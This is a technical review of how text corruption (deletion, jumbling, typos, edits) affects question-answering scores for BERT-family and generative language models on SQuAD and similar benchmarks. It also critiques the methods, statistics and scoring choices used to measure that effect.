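The scores cannot rule out any of these readings, and more than one could be true. The published rates should therefore not be compared with those of another study. Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Text Data*, also corrupted both training and test data, but their 15% is the share of characters in every SQuAD 2.0 example that are replaced with a character from a neighbouring key. At that rate, 56% of five-letter words contain an error. BERT fell from 71.8 to 48.2, a loss of 23.6 points, which is about four times its loss from 15% deletion in the student project.

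### Systems trained on noise

Corrupting the training data changes what the drop measures even when every answer position is correct. Write F(a, b) for the score of a system trained on text a and tested on text b. The usual robustness test reports F(clean, clean) − F(clean, corrupted). Hu and colleagues' comparison gives F(clean, clean) − F(corrupted, corrupted), which equals

[F(clean, clean) − F(clean, corrupted)] − [F(corrupted, corrupted) − F(clean, corrupted)].

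The first bracket is the F1 a system loses on corrupted text when it was trained only on clean text. The second is the F1 it gains from training on corrupted text. A small drop can occur because the system handles corrupted text well or because it learned a lot from corrupted training examples, and distinguishing the two requires a system trained on clean text.

In *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues ran all the combinations for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They removed whole classes of words and measured the accuracy of BERT-base, which was 83.7% on intact data.

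| Words removed | Training only | Test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | −3.0 | −13.9 | −10.4 |
| Adverbs | −3.5 | −11.3 | −8.1 |
| Verbs | −2.3 | −9.8 | −7.4 |
| Determiners | −0.6 | −4.4 | −2.4 |

In all 14 conditions of the published comparison, the loss was smaller when the training data had the same damage as the test data. With nouns removed, for example, training on the same damage recovered 3.6 of the 13.9 points lost. In *BERTwich* (2023), training on noisy data also helped with typos in a sentiment test. On sentences with about one typo per word, BERT's scores rose as the share of noise in the training data increased from 0 to 40%.

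Corrupting the training passages seems to have little effect on scores on clean test text when the answers stay correct. In the SQuAD experiments of *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, adding typos to about 10% of the words in 20% to 40% of the training passages changed Qwen2's score from 68.0 to between 69.6 and 70.0, and Llama-2's from 85.7 to between 83.7 and 86.9.

So the student project probably understates how much an ordinary SQuAD model would lose on jumbled or shortened passages if the answer positions were right, but it may overstate the loss if they were wrong. The four models may also differ in how much they learn from noise, which would affect their ranking. These problems matter less to someone who plans to train and use a system on the same kind of noisy text, because Hu and colleagues tested that situation.

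### Where the loss starts

The claim that DistilBERT is more robust holds for deletion between the 5% and 15% levels:

| Model | F1 lost, clean to 5% | F1 lost, 5% to 15% | F1 lost, clean to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 3.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| ALBERT | | 4.8 | |
| RoBERTa | 3.1 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| BERT | 0.4 | 5.7 | 6.1 |

Exact match agrees for this range. It fell by 5.2 points for DistilBERT, 6.1 for ALBERT, 7.5 for BERT and 7.7 for RoBERTa.

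Starting from the clean score, BERT loses less than DistilBERT. At 5%, the first corrupted level, DistilBERT had lost 3.2 points, nearly half its total loss, while BERT had lost almost nothing. A graph that begins at 5% leaves out that early loss and makes DistilBERT's line look flatter. For jumbling, the claim fails from either starting point, since DistilBERT lost 3.9 points from 5% to 15% and BERT lost 3.6.

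Hu and colleagues also plotted each score as a ratio to the clean score. These ratios do include the first step, and they correctly report from these graphs that jumbling lowered BERT's F1 least.

The clean score is the right baseline, since users would otherwise have clean text, but the whole comparison depends on this single measurement. BERT's clean F1 of 86.3 is rather low. Hugging Face reaches 88.7 with a version of BERT-base after three passes through the training data, and cites published scores of 88.5 for BERT and 86.9 for DistilBERT. Replacing the students' clean scores with those published scores would give losses of 8.3 points for BERT and 8.0 for DistilBERT, so DistilBERT would again lose less. This isn't a valid correction, because the corrupted scores come from differently trained systems. But raising BERT's clean score by only 0.7 points would produce a tie.

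Hu and colleagues advise choosing a model with a strong clean score for light noise and a robust one for heavy noise, but their scores don't support the second recommendation. RoBERTa was 6.0 points ahead of DistilBERT on clean text and still 4.3 ahead after 15% deletion. By then the gap was closing by about one point for each further 5%. At that pace, DistilBERT would catch up at a deletion rate above 35%, far outside the range they tested.

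### The two methods at equal loss

Interpolating between the published scores gives each method's rate at equal loss. For a loss of 3 points, BERT's target is about 83.28, from a clean score of 86.28. With jumbling, the target lies between the 10% and 15% levels:

10 + 5 × (83.69 − 83.28) / (83.69 − 82.49) ≈ 11.7%

With deletion, it lies between 5% and 10%:

5 + 5 × (85.89 − 83.28) / (85.89 − 82.63) ≈ 9.0%

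DistilBERT's target is about 82.72. Jumbling reaches it just after the 5% level and deletion just before, so the deletion figure uses the clean score as its lower end:

5 + 5 × (83.00 − 82.72) / (83.00 − 80.82) ≈ 5.6%

0 + 5 × (85.72 − 82.72) / (85.72 − 82.51) ≈ 4.7%

| Model | Jumbling for a 3-point loss | Deletion for a 3-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| RoBERTa | about 7.7% | about 4.8% |
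| DistilBERT | 5.6% | 4.7% |

All three models tolerate more jumbling than deletion, by a factor of 1.2 for DistilBERT, 1.3 for BERT and 1.6 for RoBERTa. BERT loses 5 points at 12.7% deletion, but less than 5 points even at 15% jumbling.

The factors are meaningful only if the rate is defined the same way for both methods, which seems likely for two functions from the same project but isn't certain. The rates are also sensitive to small changes in F1. If BERT's clean score were one point higher, its 3-point rate for jumbling would fall from 11.7% to about 8.7%. The figures for deletion in RoBERTa and DistilBERT also depend on F1 falling in a straight line between 0 and 5%, where there are no measurements.

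### What one run can support

Hu and colleagues report one score per model, method and level, without intervals. Because they trained on corrupted data, each point on a curve comes from a separately trained system. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so a second run with identical settings gives a somewhat different F1. Testing one fixed system on several corrupted texts avoids this source of error.

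No measurement exists of how much these four models' scores vary between training runs, but work on related models suggests the size. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) trained five BERT-like models for images and text ten times each on two tasks. The standard deviation averaged 0.3 points, and a model's best and worst runs often differed by a point or more. The spread depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the variance of accuracy over five runs was 0.24 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 18.22 on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. If those variances are in squared percentage points, the standard deviations are about 0.5 and 4.3 points.

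If the standard deviation between training runs is 0.3 points here, the difference between two models' drops, which depends on four runs, has a standard error of √4 × 0.3 = 0.6 points from training alone. The sample of questions contributes a standard error of about 0.3 if the students used the whole development set. The combined standard error is then √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 points either way.

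- From the clean score, BERT and DistilBERT differ by 0.7 points under deletion, well within that margin. The scores do not show which of them loses less.
- From 5% to 15%, DistilBERT lost 1.3 points less than ALBERT, which is on the edge, and 2.1 less than BERT, which is outside it. With a standard deviation of 0.6 per run, the margin would be about 2.4 points and neither difference would stand out.
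- For one model at one level, jumbling and deletion differ by two training runs, with a margin of at least 0.8 points. Seven of the 12 differences are larger than that. All three of DistilBERT's are smaller.

The best-supported result is therefore that deletion does more harm than jumbling at the same stated rate, at least for RoBERTa, BERT and ALBERT. Deletion did more harm in all 12 comparisons, although these are not independent tests, since they share questions and clean passages. RoBERTa's lead in F1 is also well supported, since it was at least 2 points ahead of every other model under both methods at all three levels.

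Single runs can also produce patterns that look meaningful but may be noise. Hu and colleagues read BERT's slower decline between 10% and 15% jumbling as a sign that it is more robust at high noise levels. BERT lost 2.4 points between 5% and 10%, then 1.2 between 10% and 15%. But ALBERT's losses also shrank, from 2.3 to 1.4, and most of BERT's slowdown would disappear if its score at 10% were half a point higher. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Llama-2's F1 on SQuAD was 79.0 with 20% wrong training answers, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. Training on 40% wrong answers is unlikely to be less harmful than training on 30%.

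Another training run would still not show whether the result holds for BERT as a type of model, because the comparison uses only one downloaded copy of each model. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated BERT's pre-training, the long first stage on general text, 25 times with different random choices. The original BERT that most people download scored lower on SQuAD than all 25, which they attributed to chance, differences in the training set-up or both.

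The student project also reports ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words from research on summaries, which should be close to F1 for short answers. But ROUGE-1 is between 0.42 and 0.44 out of 1, while F1 is between 79 and 90 out of 100, and chance does not explain the gap. With RoBERTa, ROUGE-1 rose slightly between 10% and 15% jumbling while F1 fell by 2.2 points. The two measures were probably not calculated on the same answers or in the same way. Finding out which is right would require the models' printed answers.

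### A sounder version of the comparison

Most of the changes are cheap.

1. Define the rate as a share of the words in every passage, and report the realised change.
2. Protect the answers or keep only those that survive throughout, and update the stored positions in the training data. Hugging Face checks its positions by printing the marked words next to the correct answer for a few examples.
3. Train every model on clean text and give the same trained system all the corrupted versions. Chance in training then largely cancels out of the drop, because the clean and corrupted scores come from the same run.
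4. Repeat the training with about five random seeds per model. To calculate an interval, resample the trained systems as well as the passages, as Sellam and colleagues do with their pre-trained models and test examples.
5. Add levels at 1% and 2.5%, since DistilBERT and RoBERTa lost about 3 points before the first level tested, and draw every curve from the clean score.
6. If the effect of noisy training data is of interest, test it separately with the four combinations of clean and corrupted training and test data.
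7. Publish the corrupted passages and each system's answers.

Steps 3 and 4 may save computing time. Training four models once on clean text and once on each of six corrupted versions takes 28 runs. Training each model five times on clean text takes 20 runs, and testing on corrupted passages needs no further training.

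## Scoring systems that write their answers

F1 suits extractive systems because they return only a stretch of the passage. A language model writes its answer freely, so it can add an explanation, correct a misspelling or decline to answer. All three change F1 even if the model understood the passage equally well. If a corruption makes any of them more common, part of the measured drop doesn't come from worse comprehension.

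### Extra words

A language model might answer the Lourdes question with "According to the passage, the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in Lourdes, France, in 1858." After normalisation this response has 16 words, and three of them make up the whole reference answer. Recall is 1, precision is 3/16, and

F1 = 2 × 3 / (16 + 3) = 0.32

The wrong answer "Saint Joseph" scores 0.40, because one of its two words is in the reference.

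*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which "Sweden" scores 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. The second score is correct only if the scoring program keeps "The", but the official SQuAD script deletes it, which raises the score to 0.50. The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini's F1 on LoCoMo, a test about long conversations, was 18.7, 36.1 and 52.9 with three different answering prompts. It attributes the whole difference to the length of the responses. The 34-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is larger than the 29.4 points that BERT-large lost when Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence.

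### Changes in length and refusals

A model that is equally wordy on clean and corrupted text will seem to lose less than it does. If every correct response scores 0.32 and every wrong one scores 0, getting another 10% of the questions wrong lowers F1 by 3.2 points, instead of the 10 it would lose if correct responses scored 1. The relative drop is unaffected.

The problem is worse if answer length changes with the corruption. Suppose a model answers clean questions with the name alone, but answers some mistyped ones with "The question seems to contain typos, but the answer is Saint Bernadette Soubirous," which scores 0.43. If the model did this on 20% of the corrupted questions, and all the correct answers had three words, average F1 would fall by 11 points even though every answer was correct. Conversely, a model that gives shorter answers on corrupted text may gain enough precision to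 hide real mistakes.

A fixed allowance for length would not solve this, because length and accuracy can be related. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) compares wordy and concise responses from the same model and measures any difference in accuracy between them as a bias. It scores the responses by recall, which extra words do not lower. Evaluators should at least report the median response length at each severity level.

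Refusals need separate counting too. In this invented example, models A and B have the same results on clean text and lose the same number of correct answers:

| Response | Clean, both models | Corrupted, A | Corrupted, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Refused | 5% | 15% | 5% |

A user can see that A has refused and ask again, but may not notice B's extra mistakes. If the corruption removed the information needed to answer, refusing is also the best response.

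### Restored and remembered answers

A language model may correct a misspelled answer, writing "high voltage" where the passage has "hg voltag", and score 1 where an extractive system scores 0. Users benefit from the correction, but it doesn't show that the language model was better at finding the answer. To compare the two kinds of system on reading alone, the evaluator should leave the answers in the passage undamaged.

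A language model may also know the answer without reading the passage. SQuAD has been public since 2016, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen the test data in training. The evaluator can test for this by asking the questions without the passages. That score is a more useful floor for corrupted passages than the score without a question, because it measures what the model can answer without help from the passage.

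### Short answers, inclusion match and model judges

The simplest remedy is to ask for a short answer and keep scoring with F1. This makes language models easier to compare with extractive systems, but only if they follow the instruction equally well on clean and corrupted text. A limit on response length can also cut off the answer if the model begins with a comment about the typos. An instruction to copy the answer from the passage makes the model less likely to correct a misspelling.

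Recall ignores extra words. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) found that, of the scores based on shared words, recall agreed best with human judgement. However, a model that repeated the whole passage would get full recall on nearly every question.

Inclusion match counts a response as correct if it contains any of the reference answers. The long sentence about Lourdes scores 1. "Bernadette Soubirous" scores 0 because it lacks "Saint", although its F1 is 0.8. Inclusion match is more lenient than F1 with long responses and stricter with incomplete short ones. It also accepts a response that lists several candidates if one of them is correct, and a model may give such responses more often when the text is unclear.

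Wu and colleagues scored language models by inclusion match because their conversational responses made F1 unsuitable. For unanswerable questions, they looked for phrases such as "I cannot answer this question", which they had collected by reading the models' responses. They checked 468 results by hand and found that 99.8% of the matches and 95.1% of the non-matches had the right label. If those rates were the same for clean and edited passages, the true drop would be about 95% of the measured one.

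The figure for non-matches is uncertain. The two percentages fit a total of 468 only if there were 41 non-matches with two wrong labels, or 61 with three. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. The check also covers only edits that left the reference answers intact, so it does not measure how well inclusion match works when the answer itself is misspelled.

A third option is to have another language model judge each response. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang et al., 2025) compared three such judges with human labels for 1,288 responses to 161 questions. The correlation with the human labels was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1 (counting a score of at least 0.5 as correct). It was 0.65 for Mistral 7B as the judge, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

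The next table gives some of their scores on Quoref, a dataset that tests whether a reader can work out who or what a passage refers to.

| Answering model | F1 | Judge: Mistral | Judge: Llama | Judge: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.9 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 57.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.1 | 85.6 | 86.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.6 | 76.0 | 64.2 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.9 | 93.8 | 90.6 | 89.7 |

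Qwen 2 7B has a much higher F1 than Mixtral, but all three judges score Mixtral higher. The judges' scores differ on Mistral 7B: Llama scores it 16 points above Qwen 2 7B, while the other two score it below. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model judges, and only 27 reached the top tier for agreement with people, so the choice of judge also needs to be checked.

Suppose a judge accepts a share a of the correct responses and a share b of the wrong ones. If the true share of correct responses is c, the measured score is

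a × c + b × (1 − c)

If the judge accepts the same fraction a of correct responses and the same fraction b of wrong ones on clean and corrupted text, the measured drop in accuracy is (a − b) times the true drop. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.10, a true fall from 80% to 70% appears as a fall from 78% to 69.5%. But if b rises to 0.20 on corrupted text, the corrupted score is 72.5% and the measured drop is only 5.5 points.

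Ho and colleagues did not test their judges on corrupted input, but they found that judges often did best without the passage. This suggests, as a precaution, showing the judge the clean question, the reference answer and the response, but not the corrupted passage. The evaluator can also label a random sample of responses by hand, separately for clean and corrupted text, to see whether a or b has changed.

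| Score | Exaggerates the drop if corruption makes | Hides part of the drop if corruption makes |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with a short-answer instruction | responses longer | responses shorter |
| Recall | the model copy misspelled answers | responses longer, so they contain more answer words by chance |
| Inclusion match | the model shorten or misspell correct answers | the model list more candidates |
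| Model judge | the judge reject more correct responses | the judge accept more wrong responses |

Inclusion match is a reasonable main score when the answers are intact and usually short, because it takes little compute and is repeatable. A judge is more useful when correct answers can take many forms. Either way, publishing the responses lets others score them again.

### Language models on edited Wikipedia passages

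Wu and colleagues tested 22 language models on two challenge sets of edited SQuAD passages. The first set has 234 questions, and the second has 442, of which 226 are unanswerable. Inclusion match fell by between 6.4% and 16.7% on the first set and between 4.4% and 28.28% on the second, relative to the score on the original passages.

| Model | Set 1, original | Set 1, edited | Relative change | Set 2, original | Set 2, edited | Relative change |
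|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.16 | 85.90 | -7.79% | 80.09 | 75.11 | -6.22% |
| Gemma 7B | 82.05 | 68.38 | -16.66% | 59.95 | 57.01 | -4.90% |
| OLMo 7B | 90.17 | 82.91 | -8.05% | 51.36 | 49.10 | -4.40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.03 | 81.20 | -7.76% | 76.02 | 66.74 | -12.21% |
| Falcon 7B | 53.42 | 50.00 | -6.40% | 32.81 | 23.53 | -28.28% |

Falcon 7B's 28.28% loss is so large partly because the model did badly to begin with. It went from 145 correct responses to 104, a loss of 41. Qwen2.5 7B also lost 41, but its relative drop was only 12.21% because it started from 336. A program that always refused would score 51.1% on this set, and eight of the 22 models, including Falcon, scored less than that even on the original passages.

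These losses do not estimate the average effect of a Wikipedia edit, because Wu and colleagues built the sets by searching for edited passages on which encoder models such as BERT had failed. This leaves out most of the edits that made no difference or helped. The encoders' own losses show how strong the selection is. DistilBERT lost 0.6% of its F1 on the full set of edited SQuAD 1.1 passages and 32.4% on the first challenge set. DeBERTa-large lost 0.5% and 15.2%, respectively.

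The language models played no part in the selection, so their losses are good evidence that edits which mislead encoders often mislead language models too. Datasets whose questions Wu and colleagues did not select based on model failures give a better idea of the usual effect. On edited HotpotQA passages, ten language models lost between 0.06% and 2.36%. On TyDi QA, changes ranged from a loss of 9.1% to a gain of 3.2%, and three of nine models improved. These losses are smaller than those on SQuAD, as one would expect without the selection, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

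Wu and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust by putting two pairs of original and edited passages in the prompt as examples. OLMo's relative drop on the first challenge set shrank from 8.05% to 0.56%, but only because its score fell more on the original passages (from 90.17 to 76.50) than on the edited ones (from 82.91 to 76.07). Mistral 7B benefited more clearly, with its score on edited passages rising from 73.08 to 77.78.

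### Degradation curves from 2026

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested five language models (Gemma 3 1B, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B) on corrupted SQuAD questions and passages. They used up to 500 prompts of at most 250 tokens each, asked the models to copy a short answer from the passage, and limited the output to 32 tokens. They corrupted the passage and question together at rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, relative to the number of tokens in the clean text.

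| Method | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Dropout | Words disappear |
| Replacement | Words become random function words, such as "the" or "because" |
| Spelling | The inner letters of words with at least four letters change order |
| Distractor | Irrelevant sentences, such as "Birds fly", appear between the original ones |

Exact match fell as the rate rose. Dropout and replacement did the most harm, spelling did less and distractors did the least. The models were more fragile on the SQuAD questions than on two multiple-choice tests. Garg and Beck show the curves as graphs and do not tabulate the scores, but other figures in the paper give a rough idea of the failure rate. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's first-layer activations whether its answer would have an F1 below 0.5. The 10% of prompts that the classifier rated riskiest included 16.4% to 33.4% of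 all failures, and 57.6% to 76.6% of those prompts did fail. The overall failure rate is

0.10 × (share of risky prompts that failed) / (share of all failures found)

which must lie between about 17% and 47%, with all corruption rates combined. This includes questions that the models would also have got wrong on clean text.

The order of the four methods is plausible but depends on how each one defines its rate. A distractor rate of 100% doubles the length of the text and leaves every original word in place, while a dropout rate of 100% removes nearly everything. Garg and Beck also meant to protect the answer, but one of their printed examples suggests that this did not always work. In it, replacement turned "84%", the answer to a question about what percentage of Egyptians supported a certain penalty, into "and%". Some of the harm from replacement may therefore come from questions whose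 answers were no longer in the text. In the spelling example, "2010" became "2100", which changes a fact instead of misspelling a word.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that replacing characters disturbs a model's tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words at the same rate. This need not contradict the mild effect of misspelling, because their rate is a share of all characters and damages far more words than the same rate in Garg and Beck's test, where it is a share of tokens. Tao and colleagues also report that, when the token change is equal, removing a content word disturbs a model's internal representation of the text more than misspelling the word does.

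Tao and colleagues measured how far noise changed the predicted next word of 18 language models, on sentences from SQuAD and four other sources. The models' curves were nearly the same for deleted words, where the average variation between models was 2.0% of their mean, and spread out more for altered characters, where it was 4.8%. This suggests that a test with typos will separate models better than one with deleted words. The result is weak evidence about accuracy, though, because a model can become less sure of the next word and still give the right answer.

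The choice of measure can reverse which of two corruptions ranks as more severe. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, altered 30% of the characters or 30% of the tokens in text given to GPT-2. Altering characters changed the model's output more (0.88 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). But altering tokens caused a larger rise in negative log-likelihood, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It rose from 3.9 to 8.6 with altered tokens and to 7.2 with altered characters.

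The most recent results for commercial models come mainly from multiple-choice tests, which avoid the problem of response length but don't require the model to find an answer in a passage. Romanou and colleagues, whose results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 appear above, also tested six open-weight models. The largest average loss was 21.6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with extra characters around the prompt. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B fell fairly steadily as the number of typos in a prompt rose, while extra spaces and line breaks had little effect.

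A single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six models in 63% of cases. Tran describes this as a reversal between two models, which would be a much stronger result. The ranking changes if any of the 15 pairs of models switches places, even if the two were almost tied. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation, so the order stayed mostly the same. It was 0.63 to 0.67 after adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

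In two other multiple-choice studies, the effect of typos depended on the test or the kind of typo. In *LANTERN* (2026), accuracy on MMLU fell consistently as the typo rate rose, but accuracy on the much harder GPQA showed no clear pattern. *LANTERN* attributes this to the difficulty of the questions. A model that is mostly guessing also has few points to lose. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five kinds of Korean typo at five levels. Errors in the letters that make up a syllable lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did, including for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Redrawing the typos at random changed average accuracy over all 25 conditions by at most 0.07 points, and accuracy in any one condition by at most 0.57.

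There seem to be no published degradation curves on SQuAD-style questions for the GPT-6 or Claude 5 models. The multiple-choice results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are a poor substitute because they come from older models and do not measure how often a model finds the right words in a damaged passage.
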